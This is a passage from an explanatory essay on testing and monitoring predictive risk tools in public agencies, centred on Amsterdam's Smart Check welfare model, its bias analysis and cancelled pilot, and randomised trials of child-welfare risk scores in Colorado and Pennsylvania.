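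In a pilot, staff see the score while they decide real cases. The agency also needs a comparison group of cases that staff decide without the score. Otherwise, it can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

Monitoring can catch faults that appear only in the running system. After launching its tool, Allegheny County discovered that a glitch had miscalculated some inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. A test on past data would have missed them, because the inputs went wrong only when the system calculated them in real time. A county can look for such faults by recalculating a random sample of 100 live scores each month from the original records. If a fault affected 3% of scores, the sample would include at least one affected score about 95% of the time.

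| Stage | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Poor predictions and gaps between groups | Anything staff do with the score |
| Pilot with a comparison group | Staff who ignore or over-trust the score, and harm from the tool | Rare harms and slow changes |
| Monitoring | New faults and changes in who applies or calls | Whether people would have fared better without the tool |

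In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that developers can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. This is a reason to run the first tests where mistakes have no consequences and to keep checking after launch.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed an investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate.

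According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

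People who receive too much in benefits have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable residents out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's article.

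Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how it reaches a score. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One official then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated and a third made the decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

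### The city's definition of fairness

The city wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups. It measured this by the false positive share, which is the fraction of all the people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
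|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flags, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, out of applicants who don't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but the fourth, the false discovery rate, was worse for Dutch applicants, whose flags were wrong more often. The city couldn't equalise all four because of the trade-off in Chouldechova's formula. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that rate measured the model's efficiency, not its effect on vulnerable groups.

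The city's measure could hide unequal risks for applicants who had done nothing wrong. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants did need investigating. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant whose paperwork was in order would still have had a 35% chance of a wrong flag, compared with 26% for a similar Dutch applicant, because fewer non-Dutch applicants, proportionally, had their paperwork in order. If the city cared most about people who had done nothing wrong, the false positive rate was the better measure, because it is the share of those people who are wrongly flagged.

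### The first bias and the correction

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

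The city also ran the check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed an investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases that hadn't needed one, they did the reverse. This made the retrained model less likely to associate facts common among non-Western applicants with errors, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

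The correction covered only nationality. The first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened this gap. The city later said that its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

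### The council of benefit recipients

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more.

According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to using year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications was disproportionate. It estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

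The team responded to some objections by cutting the number of variables and dropping age, but it went ahead despite the objection to having a model at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. He may have been right, but the argument about proportionality still needed an answer, and the court in The Hague had taken such an argument seriously in the SyRI case two years earlier. Elected city councillors could have settled the matter in public, but they first heard about the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

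### The pilot

During the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to be investigated than the old process had, and it was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

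The cut-off probably explains many of the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had needed an investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training cases and 7% of the live applications needed investigating, and nothing else differed, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

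The city reports more favourable results: the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot's size may partly explain the disagreement about bias. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. The rate for women would be about 22% higher, but a model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large by chance about 15% of the time.

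Whether the model outperformed caseworkers is harder to settle, because accounts differ on how the pilot worked. According to Lighthouse's analysis, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. According to MIT Technology Review's article, a person also reviewed the same applications. The city could have avoided this confusion by randomly assigning half of the applications to each method. Investigators who didn't know which method had screened an application could then have checked all the flagged applications and a sample of the rest.

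### Did the requirements work?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The fairness requirement gave the city a reason to stop. The city had decided in advance what kind of unfairness to look for and checked for it in live cases, and someone with authority acted on the result. The pilot caught a failure that earlier tests had missed, before the city adopted the tool permanently.

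It worked less well as a specification. De Koning explained that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but no pilot can establish that. A usable requirement would set the largest acceptable gap between groups, such as one wrong flag per 100 applicants. If the model wrongly flagged about 11% of people, the city would have needed roughly 7,500 men and 7,500 women to measure the gap between them to within one percentage point. That is more than nine times as many applications as the pilot covered. De Koning's team wanted another 12 months, which might not have been enough.

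The requirement also applied only to the software. When the pilot ended, the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, an unfinished 2024 letter to the city council, lists safeguards against bias among staff, including a second person who checks every decision on an application. That may catch careless mistakes, but two caseworkers with the same habits can make the same error. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

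Stopping was a reasonable response to the pilot's results, but it didn't show that applicants were better off with caseworkers alone. The Participation Council's main objection would have applied even if the results had been perfect, since a model can have equal error rates and still be a disproportionate way to find a few mistakes.

The public record may mislead other cities. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last edited in September 2025, still lists better accuracy and more equal treatment among the tool's advantages and omits the pilot's results.

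### A field experiment in Colorado

Amsterdam's pilot mainly tested whether the model flagged the right people. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested whether giving workers a score made children safer. Their randomised trial included 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties and ran for 17 months from November 2020.

In that county, teams of about five child protection workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned households to two groups. For one group, the teams could see a score like Allegheny's for each child, based mostly on the family's past contact with child welfare. For the other, they saw no score. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The teams didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in 73% of the cases where they could see it.

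Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which the model didn't use and the agency didn't control. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see a score. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. The number of children with the most extreme harm fell from about 15 to 6 per 1,000.

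These results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the score made no difference, an effect on the index at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 22. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index or the measure of extreme harm. The fall in injuries narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial is also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues.

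The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool and, surprisingly, the rate hardly varied with the score. But they chose different children with the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team could see a score, and on 6% when it couldn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also seemed to suffer less harm afterwards.

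Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Teams that could see the score wrote more often about siblings and custody, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". These increases were only about four percentage points each, but almost all of the fall in harm was in complicated cases, where such help would matter most.

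The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, children would have been no better off than they were when workers who could see the score made the decisions. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

The evidence on race is weaker. Among children with below-average risk, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The tool also seemed to narrow gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported it as highly significant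 because of a statistical software error, since corrected.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, with a different pattern of results. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual case records. The score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps. An agency committed to family unity would still want to know whether the extra placements were necessary. Fewer later reports don't show that they were, because people are less likely to report a family for mistreating a child who no longer lives with them.

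### What caseworkers say about a score

Trials like these can measure a tool's effect without showing how workers reason about the tool. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 filmed meetings where teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports. A random subset of the reports went to teams that could see a score.

The workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the scale. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed how often children with each score went into care, but the workers discussed only the score. They had to decide whether to investigate, and nobody had told them whether a 12 was a reason for or against it.

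When a score contradicted their decision, workers usually explained it away. They said the model relied too heavily on history, gave too much weight to things like a parent's drinking, or lacked enough information about the case. One team dismissed a score of 19 because the earlier concerns "are from the past". The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, and no significant link overall between scores and decisions. They also found no sign that workers resisted the tool on principle.

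The study covers one county soon after the tool's launch. The workers knew researchers were watching, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. A larger randomised trial in the same county found that workers who saw scores became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, so the study may have had too few transcripts to detect a small effect.

Timing may help explain why the score seemed to have a larger effect in Grimon and Mills's county. Teams there saw the score before they deliberated, whereas the Douglas County teams looked at it after reaching an initial view. It is easier to use a score to guide a discussion than to admit afterwards that the discussion went wrong. Varying the timing within one county would be a cheap and useful experiment, but neither study did this.

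### Earlier evidence from Allegheny

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince credited the Allegheny tool with modest improvements, but their evaluation relied on something close to a before-and-after comparison, which can't rule out the influence of other changes in the county. Grimon and Mills summarise this work and a later study as finding smaller racial gaps in the county's interventions, but less clear effects on children's welfare.

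Allegheny's glitch also let researchers study how screeners responded to wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the screeners' decisions had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm's scores alone would have produced. Staff can therefore be using a tool well when they ignore a score. If the county had required screeners to follow 90% of scores, it would have penalised them for noticing mistakes.

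Averages can also hide large differences between workers. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, research on these tools often ignores caseworkers' characteristics and turnover. If one screener follows every score and another follows none, the county's average will describe neither, and it may change when one resigns.

Predictive tools seem to have small effects across many agencies. Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting a predictive tool reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. The reductions were mostly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. A fall in confirmations could mean that investigators wrongly confirmed maltreatment less often or that they missed more of it.

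### Do staff set aside tools that conflict with policy?

Rodriguez and colleagues predict that they do. The Douglas County transcripts seem to support this, since the workers rejected most of the scores that contradicted their own judgment. But they complained mainly about missing context. They knew, for example, that a family was already working with a social worker, or that the person making the report was in the middle of a divorce. Someone who agreed with all of the model's aims could reject its score for the same reasons.

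Some remarks fit either explanation. The team that dismissed a score of 19 because the concerns were old might have meant that the model lacked recent facts, or that an agency shouldn't hold a family's past against it. The second reading is close to one of the New York guidelines.

The law can make the two explanations even harder to separate. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. They shouldn't investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. Workers who disregard the model's score in such cases are following policy, as Rodriguez and colleagues would expect. But the score conflicts with policy because the model doesn't use the new allegation, not because its designers defined harm differently.

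Other evidence gives the prediction little support. Northampton's supervisors acted on high scores. In Amsterdam, it was an elected official who stopped Smart Check, not the staff who used it. Douglas County's workers disregarded scores from a tool their own agency had helped develop and had trained them to use, so disregard alone doesn't show that a tool conflicts with policy. None of these studies compared a tool that fits policy with one that doesn't, so the prediction remains largely untested.

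A proper test would vary the tool's values and its information separately. Researchers could build four versions, each about equally good at predicting its own outcome, and try them on old calls so that no family suffers from a bad score.

| | Uses only the family's history | Also uses the new report |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts serious harm, which policy aims to prevent | Version A | Version B |
| Predicts family strengths, which Rodriguez and colleagues consider a departure from policy | Version C | Version D |

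Each screener would record a decision, see a score and then decide again. The researchers would count how often screeners changed their decision when the score conflicted with it. Screeners may disregard the score because of missing context, a clash of values, or both. If missing context is a cause, they should follow B more than A, and D more than C. If a clash of values is a cause, they should follow A more than C, and B more than D.

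The researchers would need about 200 disagreements for each version to distinguish a 10% rate of changed decisions from a 20% rate. If the score disagreed with one in five first decisions, that would take 1,000 calls per version. Interviews alone wouldn't be enough, because people's explanations can be wrong. In Douglas County, some workers attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which the model didn't use.

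Decisions about old calls have no consequences, so the researchers would then have to repeat the comparison in live work, using only versions that the agency could lawfully adopt. This needn't be expensive. In a large American county, a technical constraint meant that the system could display scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones, which let Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 without setting up a trial. An agency could create a similar difference by choosing at random which sessions show the score.

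In either setting, outside reviewers should judge whether each changed decision was an improvement. A screener errs by following a mistaken score as well as by ignoring a good one, but an agency that counts only how often staff follow the tool would record the first error as a success.
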